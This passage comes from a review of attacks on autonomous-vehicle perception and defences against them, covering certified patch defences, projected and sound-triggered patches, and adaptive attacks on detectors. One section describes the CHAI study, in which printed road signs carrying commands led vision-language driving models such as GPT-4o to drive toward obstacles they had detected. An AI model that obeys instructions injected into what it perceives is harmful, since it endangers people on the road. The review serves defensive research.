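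The review also includes a simulated attack in which the team pasted a pedestrian into a camera image and added matching points to the lidar data. The perception system detected the fake pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. This is weaker evidence about fusion than it appears, because the team calls the model it used, PointPillars, a fusion model but elsewhere in the paper lists it among methods that process lidar data alone. If PointPillars did not use the camera image, the test showed only that false lidar points can fool a lidar network.

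Adding sensors can also add ordinary errors. When Yu and colleagues gave PhySense three-dimensional boxes from a lidar system, its accuracy was 85.6%, well below that of the camera version. The lidar software sometimes missed objects even without an attack.

### Stripes and stereo cameras

A car without lidar can measure distance with two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. If the cameras are B metres apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an object that shifts by d pixels is

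Z = fB/d

metres away. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a shift of 15 pixels means 20 metres. A picture on a billboard has the depth of the billboard, so stereo vision can expose phantoms in much the same way as lidar.

In September 2026, researchers at the University of Florida reported that striped patterns can disrupt stereo depth estimation. Repetition is a well-known difficulty for this method because the computer has to find the same point in both images, and the stripes look alike. Suppose stripes 10 centimetres apart cover an object 20 metres away. They repeat every 5 pixels, so shifts of 10, 15 and 20 pixels between the images all give a plausible match. These shifts correspond to distances of 30, 20 and 15 metres.

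Tracking the object over time may not expose the error, because if the computer keeps matching each stripe with its neighbour, the false distance stays a fixed fraction of the true one. In the example, the estimate is three quarters of the true distance, so it is 15 metres when the object is 20 metres away and 7.5 metres when it is 10 metres away. A car approaching at 15 metres per second would measure a closing speed of 11.25 metres per second, as if the object were moving slowly in the same direction as the car. That motion would be normal for a vehicle but suspicious for a wall or a sign.

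A third camera at a different spacing would help. With cameras 0.5 metres apart, the same mistake gives 16.7 metres instead of 15, so only the true distance of 20 metres fits both pairs. Lidar would help too, because it times laser pulses instead of matching patterns between images.

### Checking signs against a map

A map can supply information that lidar cannot, such as the text of a sign. If the car's position is known, its software can look up which signs should be nearby. A camera reading of 80 on a speed limit sign that the map lists as 30 suggests an altered sign or an error. The map can also expose a hiding attack, in which the camera fails to detect a stop sign, because the sign is still on the map. PercepGuard cannot catch that attack because it needs a detected bounding box to track.

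Roads change more often than maps, however. Roadworks bring temporary speed limits, and a worker may hold up a stop sign that is on no map. An unmapped sign is poor evidence of an attack. Suppose 1% of the signs a car passes are newer than its map and one in a million is fake. Even if every fake is missing from the map, only about one unmapped sign in 10,000 would be fake. A car that ignored all unmapped signs would endanger road workers far more often than it stopped an attacker.

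A disagreement over the speed limit is less risky when the map is stricter than the camera. If the map gives 30 and the camera reads 80, the car can keep to 30 and lose only a little time. When the camera reads the lower limit, obeying it is usually safer. Always taking the lower limit stops an attacker from raising it, but a phantom can still make the car slow down or stop. To confirm a stop sign that isn't on the map, the car would need other evidence, such as a lidar measurement of a plate on a post or traffic cones that suggest roadworks.

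Frequent updates reduce the problem of old maps. Cars can report new signs as they pass, and the map operator can add a sign after enough reports. But an attacker could then try to get a phantom into the map, where it would affect cars that never passed the original picture. Requiring reports from many vehicles on different days would block a phantom that appears for half a second, but a printed sign left up for a week would be harder to exclude.

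The lookup also depends on knowing the car's position. A motorway with a limit of 120 may run 20 metres from a service road with a limit of 50, so a small position error could select the wrong sign. Khan and colleagues include false satellite signals among the attacks they reviewed. A car can check its position against landmarks and its own measured movement, but if it uses traffic signs as landmarks, the map check is no longer independent of the camera.

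### Messages from the road

Radio messages can provide information that changes too quickly for a map. A traffic light can broadcast its current colour and the time until it changes, so the car can check the colour, which neither lidar nor a map can confirm. A trailer at roadworks can broadcast a temporary speed limit, so the car does not have to treat the new sign as suspicious.

These messages need digital signatures, which let the car check who sent them and whether anyone has altered them. They also need a time and a location, or an attacker could record a valid green-light message and replay it at another junction. A signature does not prove that the content is true, because someone who breaks into a traffic light's controller could send false messages with a valid signature. They might also be able to change the light itself, so that the camera and the message agreed.

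Many junctions and roadworks have no transmitter, and an attacker can jam the radio signal where one exists. The car therefore cannot treat a missing message as evidence that a light or sign is fake. It can use a valid message to check the camera's reading, but without one it has to rely on the camera for the colour of the light.

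## Guarantees against patches of limited size

Z-Mask, SpaNN and the other patch defences described earlier did well against particular attacks, but a better attack could still defeat them. A certified defence removes this uncertainty within stated limits. Its certificate is a proof that no patch up to a certain size, whatever its content or position, can change the output for a given image. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the network and the defence.

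A network's accuracy under known attacks is an upper limit on its accuracy against the worst possible patch, because a stronger attack can only lower the score. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds, is a lower limit. If a network labels 80% of images correctly under known attacks and has a certified accuracy of 60%, its accuracy against the worst possible patch is between 60% and 80%.

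Certified recovery guarantees that the output stays correct despite a patch, while certified detection guarantees only an alarm if a patch makes the output wrong. Detection is easier to prove, but it lets an attacker trigger alarms at will.

### How double masking works

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, give a recovery guarantee for any image classifier, a network that assigns one label to a whole image. PatchCleanser doesn't try to locate the patch. It covers different parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, and chooses their size and spacing so that at least one mask always covers the whole patch. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions in each direction, the step s between masks and the mask width m are

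s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With an image 224 pixels wide, a patch of 32 pixels and six positions, the masks are 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63. A patch that sticks out beyond it must start at pixel 33 or later, which is where the second mask begins. Six positions across and six down make 36 masks.

PatchCleanser then chooses a label in up to two rounds:

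1. It runs the classifier on 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each copy whose label differs from the most common one and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If the label stays the same under all of them, PatchCleanser returns it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the most common label from the first round.

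The guarantee applies to any clean image that the classifier labels correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image, and call the mask that covers the patch M. With M in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the classifier labels it correctly. PatchCleanser could return a wrong label in only three ways, and each is impossible:

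- All 36 labels in the first round could agree on a wrong label. But the copy with M has the right one.
- A wrong minority label could survive every second mask. But M is one of the second masks, and it restores the right label.
- The most common label could be wrong and win because no minority label passed. But the copy with M would then be in the minority, and its label stays right under every second mask, so PatchCleanser would already have returned it.

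Certifying an image requires 666 masked predictions, 36 with single masks and 36 × 35/2 = 630 with pairs of masks. It also requires the true label, so developers have to do it before the network goes into a car. On the road, PatchCleanser needs only the 36 first-round predictions when they all agree, and up to 36 more for each one that disagrees.

Xiang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. Without a defence, their best classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

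| Patch size, share of image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 8% | Above 80% | 46.1% |
| 25% | Above 80% | 20.5% |

The defence reduces accuracy on clean images very little. Certified accuracy also depends on how hard the task is. On a set of only ten ImageNet classes, it was 96.4% for a patch covering 2% of the image.

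Speed is a bigger problem. Xiang and colleagues measured 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks, and a camera running at 20 frames per second records 13 frames in that time. Using fewer masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy for a 2% patch to 44.3%. When there are fewer masks, each must be larger to leave no gaps. With only four, each would cover a third of the image, and the classifier often cannot recognise an object from what remains.

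### Limiting how far a patch can reach

An earlier defence, *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020), works inside the network. It starts from the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given feature. In ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, wider than the whole 224-pixel image, so a small patch can influence most of the features. In the paper's tests, a patch covering 3% of the image made the network mislabel 99.9% of ImageNet photographs.

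PatchGuard uses networks with small receptive fields. If each field is r pixels wide and neighbouring fields start s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can affect at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ features in each direction. With fields 17 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can affect up to six features in each direction, or 36 of the 676 features in a 224-pixel image. The attacker has to give these features extreme values to outweigh the other 640, so PatchGuard looks for extreme values and masks them.

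However, a network that processes an image in fragments 17 pixels wide misses a lot of information. PatchGuard's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs was only 54.6%, and its certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image was 26.0%.

*PatchCURE* (2023) combines small receptive fields with double masking to save computing time. It can mask either the image, as PatchCleanser does, or the features from the network's early layers. If it masks the features, the early layers run only once per image, and their small receptive fields limit the patch's effect to features that the masks can cover. In a later comparison, one version of PatchCURE had a clean accuracy of 81.4% and a certified accuracy of 53.4% against a patch covering 2% of the image, somewhat below PatchCleanser's scores with a different network.

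### Objects that a patch cannot hide

A car needs more than one label per image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that list several labels for an image, but such classifiers still don't locate the objects. Certified defences for object detectors have concentrated on attacks that hide an object.

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) adds a second network to an ordinary object detector. This network is built from a certified classifier such as PatchGuard and estimates whether each part of the image contains an object. If it finds an object where the detector has drawn no box, DetectorGuard raises an alarm. If the detector draws a box where the second network finds nothing, DetectorGuard keeps the box, so the low accuracy of certified classifiers does little harm on clean images. For each object it certifies, DetectorGuard will either detect at least part of the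 object or raise an alarm.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) uses masks and raises no alarms. It divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, it covers everything on one side and runs the object detector on the rest, then does the same for the other side. This gives 120 masked images. Whatever the patch's shape, some masks will usually cover all of it and leave much of the object visible, so ObjectSeeker does not need to know the patch's size in advance.

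Because the detector finds most objects many times, ObjectSeeker discards a box from a masked image if more than 60% of it lies inside a box of the same class from the full image. An attacker could try to exploit this rule by creating a decoy box in the full image, so the certificate has to allow for decoys. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box of 1,000 pixels, and a masked image without the patch gives a box of 800 pixels, 100 of them outside the pedestrian's box. To remove this box, a decoy has to cover more than 480 of its 800 pixels. At most 100 of those can lie outside the pedestrian's box, so the decoy must cover more than 380 pixels of the pedestrian's box. Whether or not the 800-pixel box is removed, a box labelled "person" still covers at least 38% of the pedestrian's box.

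The table shows results for one object detector on two collections of everyday photographs, VOC and the harder COCO. The patch covers 1% of the image. The detector is set to find 80% of objects in VOC and 60% in COCO when there is no attack, and the last three columns give the share of all objects certified at that setting. "Far" means the patch is more than a tenth of the image's width and height away from the object.

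| Defence and images | Clean average precision | Patch far away | Patch close by | Patch on the object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, VOC | 94.3% | – | – | – |
| DetectorGuard, VOC | 93.0% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, VOC | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| None, COCO | 70.3% | – | – | – |
| DetectorGuard, COCO | 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, COCO | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

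ObjectSeeker did better than DetectorGuard despite offering a stronger guarantee, one that also covers the object's class. DetectorGuard also raised false alarms on 5.2% of clean VOC images, a rate that would produce about 3,700 false alarms an hour at 20 frames per second.

Neither defence gives much assurance against a patch on the object itself, such as a sticker on a stop sign or a pattern on a shirt. The scores also count an object as safe if the remaining box overlaps it at all. A box around just a pedestrian's arm might make a car brake, but the car could misjudge the person's size and distance.

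### Voting on every pixel

Segmentation is harder to certify because the network also has to label the pixels under the mask. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) solves this with Demasked Smoothing, which repaints the masked areas before running the segmentation network. The method can be used for recovery or detection.

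For recovery, the defence divides the image into vertical strips as wide as the largest patch it has to withstand. It makes five copies of the image and leaves each strip visible in only one of them. For example, the first copy shows strips 1, 6, 11 and so on. An inpainting network fills in the rest of each copy, the segmentation network labels all five, and each pixel gets the label with the most votes. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring strips, so it can change at most two of the five votes on any pixel. If all five copies agree on a pixel in the clean image, at least three will still agree under attack.

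This works badly for small objects. If a pedestrian fits inside one strip, four of the five copies are missing the pedestrian, and the repainting may fill the gap with empty road in all four. The vote would then erase the pedestrian even without an attack. In tests on everyday scenes with 150 classes, mIoU on clean images fell from 0.53 to 0.25. For a patch covering 0.5% of the image, Demasked Smoothing certified the correct label for 46% of pixels. But averaged over the classes, it certified only 13% of each class's pixels, compared with 41% for large classes such as road, building and sky.

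For detection, the method hides and repaints only one strip at a time and keeps the segmentation of the original image as its output. It flags any pixel whose label differs in one of the repainted copies. This leaves mIoU at 0.53 and certifies 64% of pixels against a 1% patch, but it also flags about 20% of the correctly labelled pixels in clean images, which is too many for a car to treat as suspicious.

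### Certificates that come with alarms

One simple form of certified detection for a classifier raises an alarm if the label under any mask differs from the label of the full image. If a clean image keeps its true label under every mask, any patch that changes the label of the full image will raise the alarm, because the mask that covers the patch restores the true label.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this fails. A network reads a 50 km/h sign correctly, but under some masks it reads 100. An attacker can put the patch in an area that one of those masks covers and make the network read 100 in every version of the image, so no conflict remains. The paper's method, HiCert, also raises an alarm if the network's confidence under any mask falls below a threshold, such as 0.8. The attacker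 cannot raise the network's confidence when a mask covers the patch, so HiCert can certify the sign if every wrong reading of the masked clean image has a confidence below the threshold.

On German traffic signs, this raised certified accuracy for a 2% patch from 74.3% to 91.7%, close to the network's clean accuracy of 97.5%. It also raised the false alarm rate on correctly labelled ImageNet photographs from 16.0% to 48.6%. Results for a related method imply that the network read only 54.1% of clean traffic signs both correctly and with enough confidence under every mask to avoid an alarm, so about 45% of the signs it reads correctly would set one off. Certified detection scores mean little without the false alarm rate, because a system that raised an alarm for every image would have a perfect certificate.

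### When the image already contains a patch

A developer certifies clean test images, but a car receives images that may already contain a patch. PatchCleanser can recover the right label from such an image, yet the car cannot determine whether the image is among the 62% with a guarantee. Running the same check on the road does not help, because if a patch has changed the label, the mask that covers the patch changes the label back, so the check always fails on such images.

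*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this by using up to four masks at once. If the labels under pairs of masks disagree, MRCert looks for a single mask to which any two more can be added without changing the label, and returns that label. If it finds a mask to which any three more can be added without changing the label, it also certifies that adding or changing one more patch could not alter the returned label. Removing the existing patch counts as such a change, so the clean scene must have the same label. This assumes that the image contains at most one patch within the size limit and that the network would have labelled the clean scene correctly.

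Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with patches. Among the photographs whose label changed, MRCert certified the correct label for 35.1% when the patch covered 0.5% of the image, and 24.8% when it covered 2%. PatchCURE certified none, as the theory predicts. The team needed 34 hours to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving car. But a certificate that the car could check itself would be much more useful than a percentage from a test set.

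### Patch sizes on the road

Most of these certificates are for patches covering 0.5% to 3% of the image. The largest patch in Rossolini and colleagues' test of Z-Mask measured 600 by 300 pixels in a frame of 2,048 by 1,024, or 8.6%. If that frame were resized to the 224-pixel square that PatchCleanser uses, the patch would be almost 66 pixels wide. The 46.1% certified accuracy in the table is for patches 64 pixels wide, so even that guarantee would not quite cover it.

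A guarantee for patches covering up to 2% of the frame would stop applying as a car approached an ordinary billboard. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a board 6 metres wide and 3 metres high measures 300 by 150 pixels from 20 metres away, or 2.1% of the frame. At 50 km/h, the car is 10 metres closer 0.7 seconds later, and the board measures 600 by 300 pixels.

Demasked Smoothing cannot give its recovery guarantee against a board this large. Strips 600 pixels wide divide the frame into only four strips, and the vote needs at least five copies of the frame, each with a different strip visible. ObjectSeeker handles large patches much better. When its designers enlarged the patch from 1% to 10% of the image, the share of certified objects barely changed as long as the patch did not overlap the object. For a pedestrian standing clear of a hacked billboard, ObjectSeeker offers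 the most relevant guarantee of any defence here, but a pedestrian in front of the billboard would fall into the "on the object" category, where the guarantee is much weaker.

For a traffic sign classifier, the limit on patch size applies to the cropped picture of the sign. If a sign 75 centimetres wide fills the crop, a 2% patch is a sticker about 11 centimetres square, and an attacker could easily use a larger one.

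Shape matters too, because a long strip can stick out of a square mask even if its area is small. Xiang and colleagues therefore used masks of six shapes, which together cover every rectangle up to 1% of the image. Certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet photographs was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for square patches alone.

### Several patches, limited time and false objects

A guarantee against one patch does not hold against two. PatchCleanser can withstand two patches if a pair of masks replaces each single mask, but an image then has to keep its label under every set of four masks. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for a single patch of 2%. For ObjectSeeker, splitting a 1% patch into two halves cut the share of certified objects from 18.0% to 5.1% when the patches could lie on the object, though the two-patch test used only 200 images. A lens film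 with many coloured spots, or camouflage over a whole car, is far beyond what these methods can certify.

ObjectSeeker has to process 120 masked images, but a computer can do this in parallel, which makes time less of an obstacle. With eight graphics cards and other optimisations, Xiang and colleagues reduced the delay to 40 milliseconds per original image. That is fast enough for 20 frames per second, but a car has several cameras and much less room and power for graphics cards.

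Checking only some of the frames would also save time. If PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image, a car at 50 km/h would travel 9 metres between checks. Checking this rarely may be acceptable for hiding attacks, which have to succeed throughout the car's approach, but it does not help against a stop sign that appears on a billboard for half a second.

Neither certified object detector guarantees against false objects. DetectorGuard keeps any box that the ordinary detector draws, even where its second network finds nothing. ObjectSeeker adds boxes from masked images to those from the full image, so a false pedestrian that appears in only one of the 121 images can end up in the output. Xiang and Mittal argue that hiding objects is the more urgent problem, because a car that detects an obstacle can stop even if it gets the label wrong. For traffic signs, where the label matters, they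 suggest passing each detected box to a certified classifier. That would help with a small sticker on a real sign, but the classifier would probably label a phantom stop sign as a stop sign under every mask.

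## Why covert attacks are hard to detect

Certificates cover only small patches. Against larger patches, phantoms and changes to the whole frame, a car depends on attack detectors, which look for traces such as high activations, uncertain labels or a road sign that appears for only half a second. Covert attacks leave few such traces. They may keep most of the network's output correct, look like an ordinary picture, stay inactive until a particular car arrives, or contain no unusual pattern. An attacker who knows which trace a detector looks for can also try to remove it.

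### Deleting pedestrians and leaving the street

Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, removed pedestrians from a segmentation network's output while leaving most of the scene unchanged. They computed one perturbation from 1,700 Cityscapes images that contained people, then added it to new images. No colour value changed by more than 10 steps out of 255, a difference people notice only on close inspection. They aimed to give each pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest pixel outside the person, so that road, pavement or building would fill the gap.

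Hiding people and preserving the scene are competing goals. The attack minimised

ω × (error on pedestrian pixels) + (1 − ω) × (error on all other pixels)

where the errors measure how far the output is from the one the attacker wants. Pedestrians fill so little of a typical image that ω had to be very close to 1 before most of them disappeared:

| Weight ω | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels unchanged |
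| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

The attack in the last row is less covert than it sounds. If people fill 1% of an image and the attack changes the labels of 14% of the other pixels, it alters about 15 times as many background labels as pedestrian labels. Metzen and colleagues say that a person who looked closely would probably become suspicious, because the labels are patchy. The patchiness may also be why Maag and Fischer could detect a similar attack from the network's uncertainty. But when Metzen and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each image, the perturbations achieved both goals almost perfectly.

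An attack that cleanly erases a pedestrian from the perception system's output would barely change a score averaged over the whole image. It would also pass a check on whether the output looks like a plausible street, because an empty street is plausible. Lidar could still measure the pedestrian's body, and a tracker might flag that someone had disappeared in the middle of the road.

A second network might also expose the attack. Metzen and colleagues designed another perturbation to make their network output one fixed street scene, whatever the camera recorded. When they applied it to a different network, PSPNet, the overlap between its output and the true labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%. However, the attack was no longer covert, because the output hardly resembled the intended scene.

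These perturbations require exact control of the digital image. An attacker who can only place objects in the scene has to hide the attack in other ways.

### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Early adversarial patches were garish patterns that people noticed easily. In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, the attacker takes an image generator trained on ordinary pictures and searches its output for a picture that misleads the object detector. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* describes LAP, a method that makes cartoon-like patches and checks that their colours, edges and textures look reasonable.

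Patches that imitate natural pictures weaken the defences that search for strange textures. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* explains that LGS, for example, assumes that a patch has sharper pixel variation than a clean image. Jedi, which looks for high entropy, outlined far fewer of the natural-looking patches. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but would also flag more shop signs and posters.

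Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, tried to detect natural-looking patches by separating the "aggressive" features that do the harm from the natural features that disguise the patch. During training, *NAPGuard* compares the features of normal images with those of specially aligned images, and penalises differences so that the detector learns the aggressive features. When it examines a new image, it suppresses the natural features. Wu and colleagues report that this improved average precision on natural-looking patches by an average of 60.24% over earlier methods.

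A later test suggests that the gain may not carry over to driving. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that NAPGuard had an average precision of 99.5% on INRIA, the collection of photographs of people it was trained on. Its average precision fell to between 42.9% and 58.2% on four collections of high-resolution images, where it often drew its boxes too small or missed the patch. Another defence in the test, PAD, sometimes mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches.

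The study attributes these failures mainly to the small size of the objects, so they are weak evidence of how well NAPGuard detects disguised patches. Size still matters for a car, because a distant patch looks small. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 60 centimetres wide is only 15 pixels wide at 40 metres. A patch that small is also less likely to fool the object detector, so the important range is the distances at which the patch fools the object detector but the attack detector still misses it. Average precision over a collection of photographs does not show how wide that range is.

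### Projections that come and go

A printed patch stays in place, so a road inspector or a test car can find it. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected a pattern of light onto a real stop sign. An attacker can switch the projector on for one car and then off again, leaving nothing behind. The pattern changes the colours of the real sign so that a network misses it, whereas a phantom shows an object.

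Researchers set up a projector about 2 metres from a road sign, then drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h shortly before sunset and ran the video through four networks. Two sign classifiers misread the sign in every frame, and two object detectors missed it in over 77% of frames.

The attack also evaded the patch detector SentiNet, which failed to flag 93% to 100% of the attacked frames, depending on the network, the light and the test pattern. SentiNet looks for a small region with an unusually strong influence on the network's decision, but the projection covers the whole sign, and a whole sign strongly influences the decision in ordinary images too. GhostBusters could in principle detect the projected light, but it checks signs that the network has already detected, and this attack stops the network from detecting the sign.

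Lovisotto and colleagues also tested two defences on the two classifiers, one for German signs and one for American. The table gives the share of frames in which the classifier missed the stop sign. An overcast sunset gives about 40 lux, a clear sunset about 400 and a sunny day about 18,000.

| Classifier and light on the sign | No defence | Random resizing and shifting | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
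| German, 120 lux | 99.96% | 99.55% | 20.23% |
| German, 300 lux | 56.51% | 86.78% | 48.18% |
| German, 600 lux | 12.79% | 51.37% | 10.91% |
| American, 120 lux | 100% | 100% | 0.06% |
| American, 300 lux | 99.81% | 99.98% | 0.00% |
| American, 600 lux | 69.05% | 95.71% | 0.04% |

Random changes to the image made results worse in brighter light, because the changes themselves caused classification errors. Adversarial training worked far better and lowered accuracy on clean signs by less than half a percentage point. According to the paper's summary, it stopped up to 80% of attacks, which matches the result for the German classifier at 120 lux. The training used simple digital perturbations and no projections, so it did not require advance knowledge of this attack.

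But the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Lovisotto and colleagues trained the sturdier classifiers from scratch, then tested them with projections designed for the original ones. Projections often fail on a network they were not designed for. At 120 lux, those made for the American classifier fooled the ordinary German one in only 6.8% of frames, although those made for the German classifier fooled the American one in 51.4%. Some of the protection may therefore come just from using a different network. The team acknowledges that it did not test projections designed for the retrained classifiers.

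Daylight is a more reliable obstacle. The team estimated that, at 120 lux, a $3,200 projector could work from up to 7.5 metres away, and one costing about $44,000 from up to 13 metres. A map that lists the stop sign would also expose the attack in any light.

### Patches that wait for a signal

*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes a printed patch that has almost no effect until a sound disturbs the camera's image stabiliser and blurs the picture. Poltergeist, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, used sound to blur images in the same way. In TPatch, the blur triggers the patch to hide a real object, create a false one or change a label. Cars not targeted with the sound can pass the patch safely, so a test car looking for attacks would probably record nothing unusual.

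In simulation, the attack's success rate was 88.4% for hiding objects, 91.9% for creating them and 85.7% for changing labels. The researchers counted a success only if the patch worked with the trigger and left the output unchanged without it. They then drove a small self-driving vehicle with a smartphone as its camera along closed roads. Over the best 150 consecutive frames, or five seconds of video, patches designed for the network under test hid a stop sign in every frame and created a false one in 86.4%. When the researchers blurred the picture but put no patch on the stop sign, the network missed the sign in only 3.3% of frames.

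Bumps in the road also blur the picture, so they can trigger the patch by accident. In simulation this happened about 1% of the time on average. In the driving tests, accidental effects reached 2.2% of the worst 150 frames, or about three frames. Engineers testing a single car would probably dismiss these effects as noise. A carmaker that compared recordings from thousands of cars might notice that the same poster kept producing brief false stop signs.

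TPatch is hard to discover before an attack but much less covert during one, because the whole picture suddenly blurs. In the AD² study, even methods trained only on clean images detected all the simulated blur. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing each frame's quality with the previous frame's, and giving less weight to objects detected in a poor frame. They also recommend checking the camera against lidar and maps. Simple image cleaning stopped some attacks, but only when it was strong enough to harm normal detection too.

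From the roadside, the sound worked reliably only up to about 6 metres, and the fastest test was at 15 km/h. A car at 50 km/h would stay within 6 metres of a roadside device for at most 0.9 seconds. That may be too short to hide a sign throughout the approach, but it is long enough to make a false one appear. A device on a following car, or attached to the target car itself, would not have this time limit. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the false detections would make a complete driving system brake or crash.

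### Written signs that a driving model obeys

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. DriveLM, a research system, gives such a model images from six cameras and a series of questions about them, then uses the answers to choose an action such as braking or turning. A model that can read may correctly interpret a road worker's handwritten sign, but it may also follow a sign put up by an attacker.

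In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this with short, readable commands on signs. In one DriveLM example, pedestrians were crossing in front of the car and the correct action was to brake. With the attacker's sign in view, the model chose to turn left, although its answers still mentioned the pedestrians. Against GPT-4o, the attack produced the attacker's intended action in 81.8% of tests on the images used to design the signs, and at almost the same rate on new images.

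The team also printed signs for a small robot car with another robot blocking its path. They photographed the scene from the robot's camera in different positions and lighting, and recorded whether the model gave the command to proceed. The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's action:

| Test | Model | No sign | With the sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DriveLM, new images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
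| DriveLM, new images | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL, a smaller model with public weights, looks more resistant, but it made the dangerous choice in a third of the DriveLM tests that had no sign. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to mislead on new images because it reads text better. If so, improving a model's reading could make this attack easier unless the model also learns which text to ignore.

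In one robot test, GPT-4o's written explanation identified a robot ahead and mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but it still recommended moving forward because a sign suggested this was safe. The model perceived the scene correctly but made the wrong decision.

That leaves an attack detector with little to find. The sign is a real board, so lidar measures a flat surface where the camera shows one. The sign does not need a strange texture. On DriveLM with GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain black and white worked 66% of the time, and optimising the colours as well raised this to 84%. The segmentation model can label the sign correctly with high confidence, the sign can stay up for hours, and it moves through the image like any other roadside object. A person could read the sign and become suspicious, but the attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish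 and English.

Burbano and colleagues propose three kinds of defence, none of which they tested:

- **Filters** would look for commands in the image, for injected commands in the model's output, or for both together.
- **Safety training** would teach the model to disregard such text.
- **Provable defences** would adapt the masking methods for patches, since a mask that covers the sign also removes the command.

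Each defense has to leave legitimate signs working. Removing all text from the image would stop the attack, but the car could no longer follow a road worker's sign. Verifying who issued a command is practical in a home with a few known users, but not on a public street. A proof that no text within a certain area can change the car's action also means that a genuine sign of that size cannot change it.

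Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system should judge whether a command suits the car's surroundings and its task. One simple version would let written signs make the car more cautious but never less, so no sign could make it drive towards a person its other systems had detected. An attacker could still use a sign to stop the car, and the system would need to separately handle road workers who wave traffic through a red light.

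The study did not test production cars. GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and InternVL are general models without special training for driving, and the DriveLM tests used recorded images. Newer models or driving-specific training might reduce the attack's success rate, but that would need testing.

### Attackers who design around the detector

An adaptive attack targets a particular detector, whereas the other covert attacks try to leave few traces for detectors in general. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lets the attacker attack once the defence is complete and respond to any later changes the defender makes.

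In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten detection methods they attacked. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use. One caught 99% of simple attacks, but against a stronger attack it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. Another appeared to work because the test images were handwritten digits with pure black borders, which the attacks altered. On colour photographs, it could not distinguish attacked images from clean ones.

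A failed attack can also make a detector look stronger than it is. One of the ten methods randomly switches off parts of the network and checks whether the output stays the same. It still detected 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. Their formula had made it difficult to search for a perturbation, and a different formula defeated the detector.

Many researchers began testing their defences against adaptive attacks, but these tests could still miss attacks that worked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the designers had tried to test them this way. No single method worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks need careful adjustment to each defence and cannot be automated.

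This history comes mostly from digitally altered images tested on image classifiers, so it does not prove that a printed patch can defeat a defence in a car. Still, it makes tests by a defence's own designers weak evidence of robustness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the same history and concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness, proofs and the ability to work with large models. It says adversarial training has held up best in tests, though the method often fails against kinds of attack not included in the training.

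### Detecting an attack and undoing it

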